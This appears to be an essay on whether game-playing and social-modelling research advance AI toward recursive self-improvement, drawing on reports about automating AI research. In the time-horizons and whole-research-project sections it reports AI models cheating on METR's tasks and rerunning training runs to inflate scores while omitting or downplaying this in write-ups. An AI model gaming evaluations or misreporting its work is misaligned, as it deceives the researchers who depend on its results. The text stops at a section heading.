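# Game learning and models of social behaviour as routes toward general intelligence

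## What are the sub-problems, and what is an intelligence explosion?

Game learning and social modelling are two long-standing branches of artificial intelligence (AI) research. In game learning, researchers build programs that learn to play games such as chess, Go and Minecraft. In social modelling, they build programs that infer what a person thinks, predict what people will do, or act among other agents. Both have practical uses, but many researchers also treat them as sub-problems, meaning limited tasks that they study partly in the hope of learning about general intelligence. General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across most cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones.

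An intelligence explosion is accelerating AI progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. Whether work on games and social behaviour brings one closer depends on how much it improves AI systems' ability to do this research, from choosing questions to running and interpreting experiments. Good play or accurate predictions do not establish that ability, since a program can beat every human at Go and be unable to help with AI research.

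### Learning to play games

Early chess and checkers programs used explicit rules and compact descriptions of the board. Strong chess programs worked this way for a long time. They searched ahead through possible moves and scored the resulting positions with rules of thumb their programmers had written for chess, little of which helped in other games.

Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, let programs acquire such knowledge for themselves. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the process as a loop. The agent (the program that acts) receives an observation and chooses an action according to its policy, a rule that links observations to actions. The environment then changes and returns a reward. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that lead to reward become more likely. The aim is to maximize the expected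 value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. In Go, the only reward may be a win or a loss at the end.

Self-play solves the problem of finding an opponent by having the program play against copies or earlier versions of itself, so the opposition gets stronger as the program does. The method can go wrong in games structured like rock-paper-scissors, where a new version may beat the last one but lose to the one before. Its other limits, according to Zhang and colleagues, include heavy computing requirements and the risk of settling on a mediocre strategy.

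DeepMind's AlphaZero combined these ideas. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, a search procedure looks ahead along the promising lines, and the network trains on the results of search and play. Starting from random play and given only the rules, AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). However, DeepMind had to train it separately and design the network's input and output layers by hand for each game.

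"Learning many games" can mean several things. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems by what they carry from one game to the next. Some carry over only the learning procedure. DreamerV3, for example, uses one training configuration on more than 150 tasks but learns a new model for each. Others carry over the trained network itself, as with Gato, a single network that handled Atari games, robot control and language. Still others adapt during the test. REGENT retrieves examples from demonstrations of a new game, and Twin experiments in the game to work out its rules.

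Language models were developed outside game research. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and developers usually then train it further to follow instructions and reason. To play a game, it needs a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. The harness can handle much of the task. Luo and colleagues report that four agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed Minecraft's main quest in about 27 hours by writing 2,783 short programs, but the agents issued high-level commands through a software library instead of using a keyboard and mouse.

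Researchers test whether an agent has learned or only memorised by giving it held-out tasks, which they keep out of training. How much such a test shows depends on what they withheld. A new map usually keeps the same controls and rules. A new mode of the same game may change the rewards or the opponents, and Atari agents have failed under changes that small. Luo and colleagues point out that even success in an entirely unseen game may come from familiar skills such as navigation, with little reasoning about unfamiliar rules.

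### Three kinds of work on social behaviour

"Models of social behaviour" covers projects with different aims. Some try to infer what a particular person believes, wants and intends, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. A typical test describes someone who was out of the room when an object moved and asks where that person will look for it. The right answer depends on the person's false belief about where the object is, not on its actual location. Predicting behaviour is a weaker achievement. Luo and colleagues discuss Maia4All, a system that predicts the moves of individual chess players, and caution that accurate predictions do not establish what a player prefers.

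Other projects predict or simulate many people at once. Generative Agents (2023) placed characters driven by a language model in a virtual town called Smallville, where one character's intention to hold a party led to a party that nobody had scripted. Project Sid put such agents in Minecraft, where they negotiated taxation in the village chat. The aim is usually to simulate a group that behaves like a real one. A simulation can get a population's averages right while being wrong about nearly every individual in it, so success at this scale is weak evidence of an ability to infer what one person is thinking.

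A third line of research, in which agents learn among other agents, combines game learning with social modelling. Zhang and colleagues explain that this is especially difficult because the other agents' actions also affect what happens, so the environment appears to each learner to keep changing. Pluribus, a superhuman program for multiplayer poker, and AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, both faced opponents whose plans they could not see. Neither needed to be a good model of people. Pluribus developed its strategy by playing against itself, without records of human games, and such a program may win a lot of money from a human player without modelling why that player bluffs.

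### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the classic statement of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) quotes it in *The Singularity* and fills in the steps Good left implicit. Their combined argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose there is an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
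2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than any that humans can design.
4. If humans designed the ultraintelligent machine, it is itself one of the machines that humans can design. So it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The same reasoning applies to that successor, and to each machine after it.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He thought it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry and that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones. He expected the first to be built by 2000. It wasn't, but his argument doesn't depend on the date.

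Step 5 is the weakest because a machine might be able to improve on itself without the improvements continuing at a useful size. Chalmers restates the argument to show this. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", his term for disasters, unwillingness to go on, or deliberate prevention.

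The move from AI+ to AI++ relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th successor is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above the starting point. Chalmers regards such diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but he finds some version of proportionality plausible. Models of economic growth cover the same issue with more data.

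"Intelligence" may not name a single measurable thing, and Chalmers offers a version of the argument that doesn't depend on it. Let G be any capacity that can differ between systems, and let G′ be the highest level of G that a system can build into another system. G is self-amplifying if we can create systems with more G than we have, and if, from that point on, every increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in G′. If a large enough increase in G also always produces some increase in another capacity we care about, H, such as the ability to do science, then an explosion in G will produce one in H. An explosion can fail to happen because no capacity is self-amplifying, because increases in the self-amplifying capacity don't increase the others, or because someone or something stops the process.

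This version is more useful for judging sub-problems. AI research ability is the obvious candidate for G (Chalmers's own example is programming ability). Skill at Go is not a candidate, because getting better at Go does not make a system better at building Go players. If G is AI research ability, scientific and technological progress in general would belong under H. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) addresses this wider effect, suggesting that AI able to accelerate research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years.

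Chalmers says that an intelligence explosion could in principle start from a system well below human level overall, provided that it could improve itself or design better successors. This contradicts the usual assumption that general intelligence must come first. He doubts that such systems are easy to find. But if he is right about the principle, a narrow skill at AI research could matter far more than a broad gain in ability that left AI research no better.

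### Four ways a sub-problem could contribute

Work on a game or a social task might contribute to an intelligence explosion through its method, the trained system, the ability under study or the test.

Method reuse occurs when a technique that researchers developed for a sub-problem later helps them build a general system. *Beyond Games* (2023) reviews applications outside games of the look-ahead search used in AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor. Many of these applications have only one "player", so the role of self-play in them is not obvious, and some papers use the term for procedures in which nothing plays against itself. The applications are also specialised, so they fall short of reuse in a general system.

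Skill transfer means that training a system on one task improves that same system's performance on a different task. The model in *NitroGen* (2026) learned from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. On unseen games, its success rate was up to 52% higher in relative terms than that of models trained from scratch (a rise from 25% to 38% would be a gain of that size). This is good evidence that skills transfer between games, but it does not test whether they transfer from games to research.

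A sub-problem may instead be a missing component, an ability that the full system needs. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into ten faculties, including social cognition. They hypothesise that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. On that view, work on theory of mind could supply an ability that a system lacks. But their list covers human abilities in general, and a system might be poor at understanding people and still be excellent at improving AI.

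The measurement value of a sub-problem is what we can learn from its scores about a system's other abilities. ARC-AGI-3 is one such test, made up of unfamiliar interactive games without written instructions. A system has to discover how each game works, infer the goal and decide how to act, so one might hope that success is evidence that it can investigate other unfamiliar things. Luo and colleagues note that scores also depend on the harness and on how much effort the model's settings allow, so part of the result may be due to the set-up.

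These claims are easy to confuse, as AlphaZero shows most clearly. Its learning method mastered three games, but *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well, so the method carried over between games but the skill did not. NitroGen's skill did carry over to new games, but it learned by imitating recorded players, a general technique that owes nothing in particular to games. NitroGen therefore doesn't show that game research has given AI developers a new method.

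A program can master an isolated task by a method that is no use in the full system, so isolating a component proves less than it may seem to. Whether progress on a part is progress toward the whole is also disputed. As a measurement, a test can still be informative even if practising on it teaches a system nothing of wider use, much as an eye test can identify people who should not drive without making anyone a better driver. Training and measurement can also interfere with each other. Burnell and colleagues want private, held-out test sets because a system that has already seen the solutions or strategies for particular items may score well on them without being generally capable. A developer who trains a model heavily on a set of games, hoping its skills will transfer, may therefore spoil those games as a measure of whether the skills transferred.

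## What would AI need to be able to do for an intelligence explosion?

AI research has many parts, and a system could be excellent at some and hopeless at others. The value of a sub-problem therefore depends on which parts AI systems still do badly. For example, if agents already write training code well, a game that teaches them to write it slightly better adds little, but one that taught them when to give up on a bad idea might add a great deal.

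### The tasks in AI research

Economists who study automation usually break jobs into tasks, often with O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations. Its entry for computer research scientists begins with analyzing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost any of their work. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, breaks down the work at leading AI companies in more detail. It sorts more than sixty tasks into six categories and rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. A 0 means AI adds nothing, a 3 means it does large chunks of the work under close human direction, and a 5 means it does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

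OpenAI's September 2026 report *Research acceleration* applies these categories to the company's own coding agents. The last column below lists the game or social skill that seems closest to each category, but the resemblance is not evidence that practice at one improves the other.

| Category | Work it covers | Closest game or social skill |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Planning in strategy games, except that a game supplies the goal and the legal moves |
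| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Experimenting to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game |
| Build | Code and datasets | Little, unless a test scores each attempt |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, live services | Watching a changing situation in a real-time game and stepping in |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployments, outside work | Inferring hidden rules from what happens |
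| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Theory of mind, since the writer has to judge what a colleague knows |

Research is most like a game when there is a fixed score to improve. For Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the company set 18 models to work on the nanoGPT optimizer speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. It carried out 153 runs, some lasting eight days. The goal is clear and an agent can keep trying until its score improves, as in a game. Agents have already beaten human experts at improving small models of this kind, according to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

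Research tasks outside the last row of the table also require social reasoning. For instance, an agent often has to work out what a researcher wants from ambiguous instructions. But understanding people could matter less as AI takes over more of the research. Epoch AI points out that AI systems may not need to write memos summarising their findings if they can communicate with each other in other ways.

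Epoch AI describes its ratings as subjective, and nobody knows which tasks AI must take over before an intelligence explosion can begin. It could begin well before AI does everything, because partial automation already makes researchers faster. Future systems might also make progress in ways very different from human research, which a list of human researchers' tasks would leave out.

### Would progress accelerate?

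In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) think at least some speed-up is plausible if AI systems could do all of this work. The speed-up might not keep growing, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use an economic growth model to work out when it would keep growing.

Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much developers can get out of a given amount of computing power, and let R be the amount of research effort. In the model,

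growth rate of A ∝ R^λ × A^(−β)

where the growth rate is a percentage rate, such as 10% a year. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the pace picks up when more researchers work at once. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better.

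While humans do the research, R depends on how many researchers a company can hire. Once AI does it, better software also provides more research effort on the same chips, so R rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for R makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1. This is a more precise form of Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

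With λ = 1, the arithmetic is simple:

- At r = 1.2, β is about 0.83 and the growth rate is proportional to A^0.17. Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 12%, so the next doubling takes about 11% less time. If the first takes a year, the tenth takes a little over four months.
- At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth.
- At r = 0.8, β is 1.25 and the growth rate is proportional to A^(−0.25). Each doubling takes about 19% longer than the one before, and the tenth takes nearly five years.

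With r = 1.2, the model implies infinitely many doublings within about nine years, so it must stop applying at some point. Even with r below 1, handing research to a huge number of AI systems could suddenly raise R, causing a large jump in progress before it began to slow.

Researchers estimate r from the history of software. When λ = 1, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort to date. If that effort doubles while efficiency rises 2.3-fold, r is 1.2. Estimates fall on both sides of 1, with wide margins of error, partly because computing power grew alongside the number of researchers, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the researchers' work. An estimate that attributes to researchers the gains that came from having more chips for experiments will be too high for a future in which only the number of AI researchers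 grows. The value of r may also change over time, since a field could have an r of 1.2 for one decade and run short of good ideas in the next.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano partly disagree. They find that a faster rise in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up, Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

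Even if METR is right, we can't infer r from a doubled pace. The doubling could be a one-time gain from giving researchers better assistants, since Anthropic's staff told METR that research progress comes mainly from people working with AI's help and much less from fully autonomous AI work. The index behind the estimate also covers tasks with easily checked answers, which could exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check much of this.

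### The limits of computing power

In the model above, AI can supply unlimited research effort. But much of AI research consists of experiments that need computing power, and a million AI researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Chan and colleagues list computing power among the things that could dampen an acceleration. OpenAI calls it a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks diminish.

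Changing the model shows how much this could matter. Suppose research effort depends equally on thinking and computing power, so that R is proportional to A^0.5 × K^0.5, where K is a fixed stock of chips. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(0.5λ−β), and progress accelerates only if r exceeds 2. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 26% longer than the one before. The even split is only an illustration, but it shows that an estimate of r slightly above 1 is not enough to establish whether progress would accelerate.

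One good reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This helps most when researchers can learn what they need from small models, but results on small models sometimes don't hold for large ones. The other is that a better researcher learns more per experiment by choosing the right ones to run. If so, a shortage of computing power makes good judgement about experiments more valuable and having many AI researchers less valuable.

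METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. It said it had little confidence in this conclusion and that its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the review. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

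### What agents do inside OpenAI

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company classified the text its agents produce using Epoch AI's categories. Every category grew between January and August, notably technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. People still set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system.

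The company's November report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that some of the improvement may have come from a change in what people chose to delegate. If researchers learn what agents are bad at and stop asking them to do it, the success rate will rise even if the agents are no better.

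Success rates varied widely between tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that they did better at communication (69%) and analysis (58%) than at building research infrastructure (43%). *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives a figure of 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. Like games, these environments give a model something to practise on and a score for doing it well. Agents are therefore still unreliable at making the kind of sub-problem that might train their successors.

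The high communication score of 69% does not show that agents are good at theory of mind. Summarising results for a colleague takes some sense of what the colleague knows, but an agent can often write an adequate summary by following a familiar format.

OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pretraining researchers (who work on the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text) credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea alone but said it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

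### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) compares AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For OpenAI's o3, one of the best models of early 2025, it was about 110 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

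A model with a ten-hour horizon would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person ten hours and resemble METR's, which mostly have clear instructions and an answer that a program can check. This does not mean that the model can do anything a person can do in ten hours. An agent that fails half the time may also be less useful than it sounds, because somebody has to check its work to find the failures.

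The measurement gets harder as models improve. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model tried to cheat more often than any public model METR had tested before. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, its usual rule, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR said it did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

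Measuring how long people take on long tasks is also expensive. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only 5 of these and estimated the rest. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the same tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase, so a straight line on METR's chart need not represent steady progress.

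Time horizons on real work are much shorter than on METR's tasks. Naam calculates that AI systems reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the AI's favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's tasks give figures 41 and 33 times as long. Some of the gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the code might finish the same task in a tenth of the time. Naam's 80% threshold also gives a much shorter horizon than a 50% threshold would. OpenAI's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of around two hours on its researchers' work, still well short of the 11.3 hours METR measured for an earlier model.

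METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), found that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that performance on tasks requiring judgement lagged behind. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of the harder tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

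### Whole research projects

An agent that succeeds on separate tasks may still be unable to carry out a project from start to finish. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested this by asking models to invent something that humans had already invented but the models had never seen. The human invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop a new training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, on the kind of chips used to train AI, and no internet access.

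Neither came close. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over the existing technique, and even that small improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. A generous reading, which ignores how much the method slowed training, gives 35%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models also reran nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them.

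Carrying out a good idea remains difficult even for an AI system that already knows it. Epoch AI also tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, but it still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO and abandoned it after several negative experiments, although the method works. Giving Fable 5 the text of the paper was not enough either. SDPO is only one invention, however, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

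Kirgis and colleagues looked at less clearly defined research. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, one agent per question, and had researchers who had written the papers review the results. This method, which they call a shadow evaluation, prevents the agent from looking up the answer and uses reviewers who know the question very well. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and whether developers can control them. The other was about detecting when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, is given data unlike what it was given before. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit and further credit for experiments.

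The agents handled the engineering well: they surveyed the literature, fixed faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nearly all the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The result contrasts with OpenAI's low figures for building, probably because an agent has more freedom when it starts its own small project than when it must change a large company's existing code.

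The research itself was poor. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the reviewers gave the personas paper a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1. They said the agents' initial hypotheses were similar to their own, so the agents had started sensibly. The agents then tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and dropped them. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards, though they finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

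Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to send drafts to AI reviewers, including a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. That copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later identified. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but they did not collect better data. Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, they seem to have reported their results honestly, but they treated weak findings as worth publishing.

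Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the faults were serious enough that a blind review would probably have reached the same verdict. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software also failed in much the same ways.

### The scarce abilities

AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought that engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. They were broadly right, but experiments since then suggest that agents can produce plausible hypotheses. Agents are much worse at choosing which questions deserve the effort, recognising a dead end, and judging whether a result is any good.

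The evidence about choosing questions is the least direct. Kirgis and colleagues supplied the questions themselves, so their agents failed at a later stage. At OpenAI, agents do little high-level planning, but this may be partly because researchers prefer to do it themselves. METR's test is more informative because a model that designs an evaluation has to decide what is worth finding out. However, Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would perform better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. This is like comparing two moves in a game, whereas a researcher usually has no list of moves to choose from. The result still suggests that part of this skill is within reach, and one OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

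To abandon dead ends well, an AI must judge whether the negative evidence is strong enough to justify quitting. The agents in the shadow evaluations quit too early on their best ideas and then persisted too long with a weak one. Fable 5.1 dropped a working method because its first few experiments went badly. Each time they quit, the agents read too much into a little negative evidence. A good researcher would check whether the experiment was large enough to detect the effect and whether a bug could explain the result.

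Judging results may matter most, because it could help AI develop the other two abilities. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable automatic judge of research quality would let developers train agents on research in the same way. The AI reviewers in their study look promising because they rejected both papers for many of the right reasons, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts. A Go program doesn't have to learn to judge who has won, because the rules determine it.

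It is unclear how much the lack of these abilities limits progress today. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of AI development is open-ended research and how much is improving well-defined scores, which agents already do well. If it is mostly improving scores, AI could speed up progress considerably while people still made the important decisions. METR's findings at Anthropic are consistent with this. Human decisions would then make up a growing share of the remaining work, and the pace would depend increasingly on how quickly people could make them.

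## Is progress on a part progress toward the whole?

A program that learned when to abandon a losing plan in a strategy game would seem to have one of the abilities AI research agents lack. Whether this is progress toward a better research agent depends on how the program does it and whether the same approach works outside the game. Researchers have argued over this kind of inference since the 1950s, at first mostly about chess.

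### Chess as a model of thinking

In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs, wrote that attempts to program chess indicated how well researchers could understand and build intelligent machines. The case for this view has four steps.

1. People need reasoning, planning and judgement to play chess well.
2. A chess game can continue in far too many ways for a machine to check them all, so a machine also needs an intelligent way to choose which ones to consider.
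3. A machine that plays well must therefore contain some of the mechanisms of human thought.
4. Those mechanisms will help with other problems.

The three were optimistic about the last step. That same year they predicted that within ten years a computer would discover an important theorem and compose music of artistic merit, and that this would take only "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. Two years later a ten-year-old beginner beat their chess program in 35 moves, as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reports in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965).

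John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", made a more modest case for chess in a 1989 talk, *The Fruitfly on the Fly*. He compared it with the fruit fly, *Drosophila*, an idea he credited to the Soviet computer scientist Alexander Kronrod. Elephants are more useful than fruit flies, but geneticists study flies because they can breed a generation in two weeks, keep thousands in a bottle and feed them for almost nothing. On this view, a chess program is useful if it shares some mechanisms with a general intelligence and makes them easier to study, even if it isn't a primitive version of one.

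The comparison assumes that the mechanisms are shared. Flies and elephants inherit traits in much the same way because they have common ancestors. Nothing similar guarantees that a chess program works like a general system, so researchers have to show it in each case.

McCarthy's own example shows how this can fail. In an endgame from Hans Berliner's 1974 thesis, White wins by walking the king around a group of pawns and capturing one of them. A person can see that Black's king has to stay within a small area to stop another white pawn from becoming a queen, so Black's exact moves don't matter. Berliner used the position to argue that programs needed an overall strategy, because a program that looked only five moves ahead would miss White's plan. In 1989 McCarthy asked entrants in the world computer chess championship to try it. Every program found the answer by brute force within 20 seconds,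 so a position that had tested planning in 1974 was now mainly a test of computing speed. If the king had started further away, the plan would have taken up to 14 moves instead of 10. A person would have found that no harder, but a program would have had to search further ahead.

IBM's Deep Blue used the same general approach on a much larger scale to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second on special chips and scored them with rules its developers had tuned for chess. In his review of the match, McCarthy estimated that this standard of play took many millions of times as much computing as a human player uses, and he took this as a measure of how little researchers understood about intelligence. He blamed the field's fixation on winning tournaments, which he compared to geneticists spending their time breeding flies to race. That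 would have produced some science, he wrote, but mainly "very fast fruit flies".

Deep Blue showed that step 2 was false, and without that step, good play is no evidence of anything like human thought. But chess can still be useful as a fruit fly for AI. AlphaZero later mastered chess with a learning method that also worked for shogi and Go, so two solutions to the same sub-problem can differ greatly in how well they apply to other problems. Newell's *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* (1983) separates the tasks that AI systems perform, such as playing games and diagnosing illness, from the functions that any intelligent system needs, such as representing a problem or acquiring knowledge. Deep Blue greatly advanced the task of playing chess but did very little to advance any of these functions.

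### One reward, many abilities

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, would rather not divide intelligence into parts at all. They hypothesise that an agent could acquire most or all of its abilities by pursuing a single reward. Their argument is roughly this:

1. In a rich environment, getting a lot of reward takes many different abilities.
2. An agent that gets a lot of reward there must therefore have those abilities.
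3. A powerful enough agent can learn to get a lot of reward by trial and error.
4. Such an agent, in an environment as rich as the natural world, would therefore become generally intelligent.

To avoid hunger, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the hiding places. Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward may hardly matter. An agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might need to understand tides, invent quarrying technology and persuade people to help.

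The best evidence in "Reward Is Enough" comes from Go. Researchers had studied openings, tactics and endgames separately and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero's only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, yet it learned all of these together, along with skills nobody had managed to define precisely, such as balancing influence against territory.

The first two steps are close to true by definition, since anyone who does a task well must have the abilities it requires. Herbert Roitblat objects in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the thesis is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and that its proponents repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. The proponents could be wrong about step 3, and they give no guarantee of how much experience an agent would need. A rich environment is not enough without a learner that can make use of it. For example, no squirrel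 has invented farming, though the natural world would richly reward one that did.

The hypothesis gives limited support to research on games. It favours reinforcement learning, which games helped to develop, but it also implies that an agent has no reason to acquire abilities its environment doesn't require. Go requires neither language nor judgement about which questions are worth asking, so even learning to play it perfectly would not produce these abilities.

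Two of the same researchers, Silver and Sutton, later acknowledged in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that game-playing agents "did not leap the gap" between simulations with one precisely defined reward and the open-ended problems of the real world. Language models became far more general by learning from human text, but Silver and Sutton think they lack AlphaZero's ability to discover knowledge for itself. They argue that good human data is running out and cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made, so agents will have to learn from their own experience. According to rustj, in *The Shape of the Ask*, Silver repeated this criticism of language models in an April 2026 interview. By then, the contrast between language models and game-playing agents was less sharp, because developers were also using reinforcement learning to train language models.

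Silver and Sutton's clearest example is AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. This is much like a game, since the checker determines whether an attempt succeeded. For other work, Silver and Sutton suggest using real-world measurements such as costs, error rates or exam results as rewards. An error rate would be enough for improving a small AI model, but no instrument measures whether a research finding was worth having. They propose that a neural network could combine measurements to suit a user's goal and adjust the combination in response to feedback. That might work for research, but it would depend on people recognising good results, which is the ability agents most need to acquire.

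### The first-step fallacy

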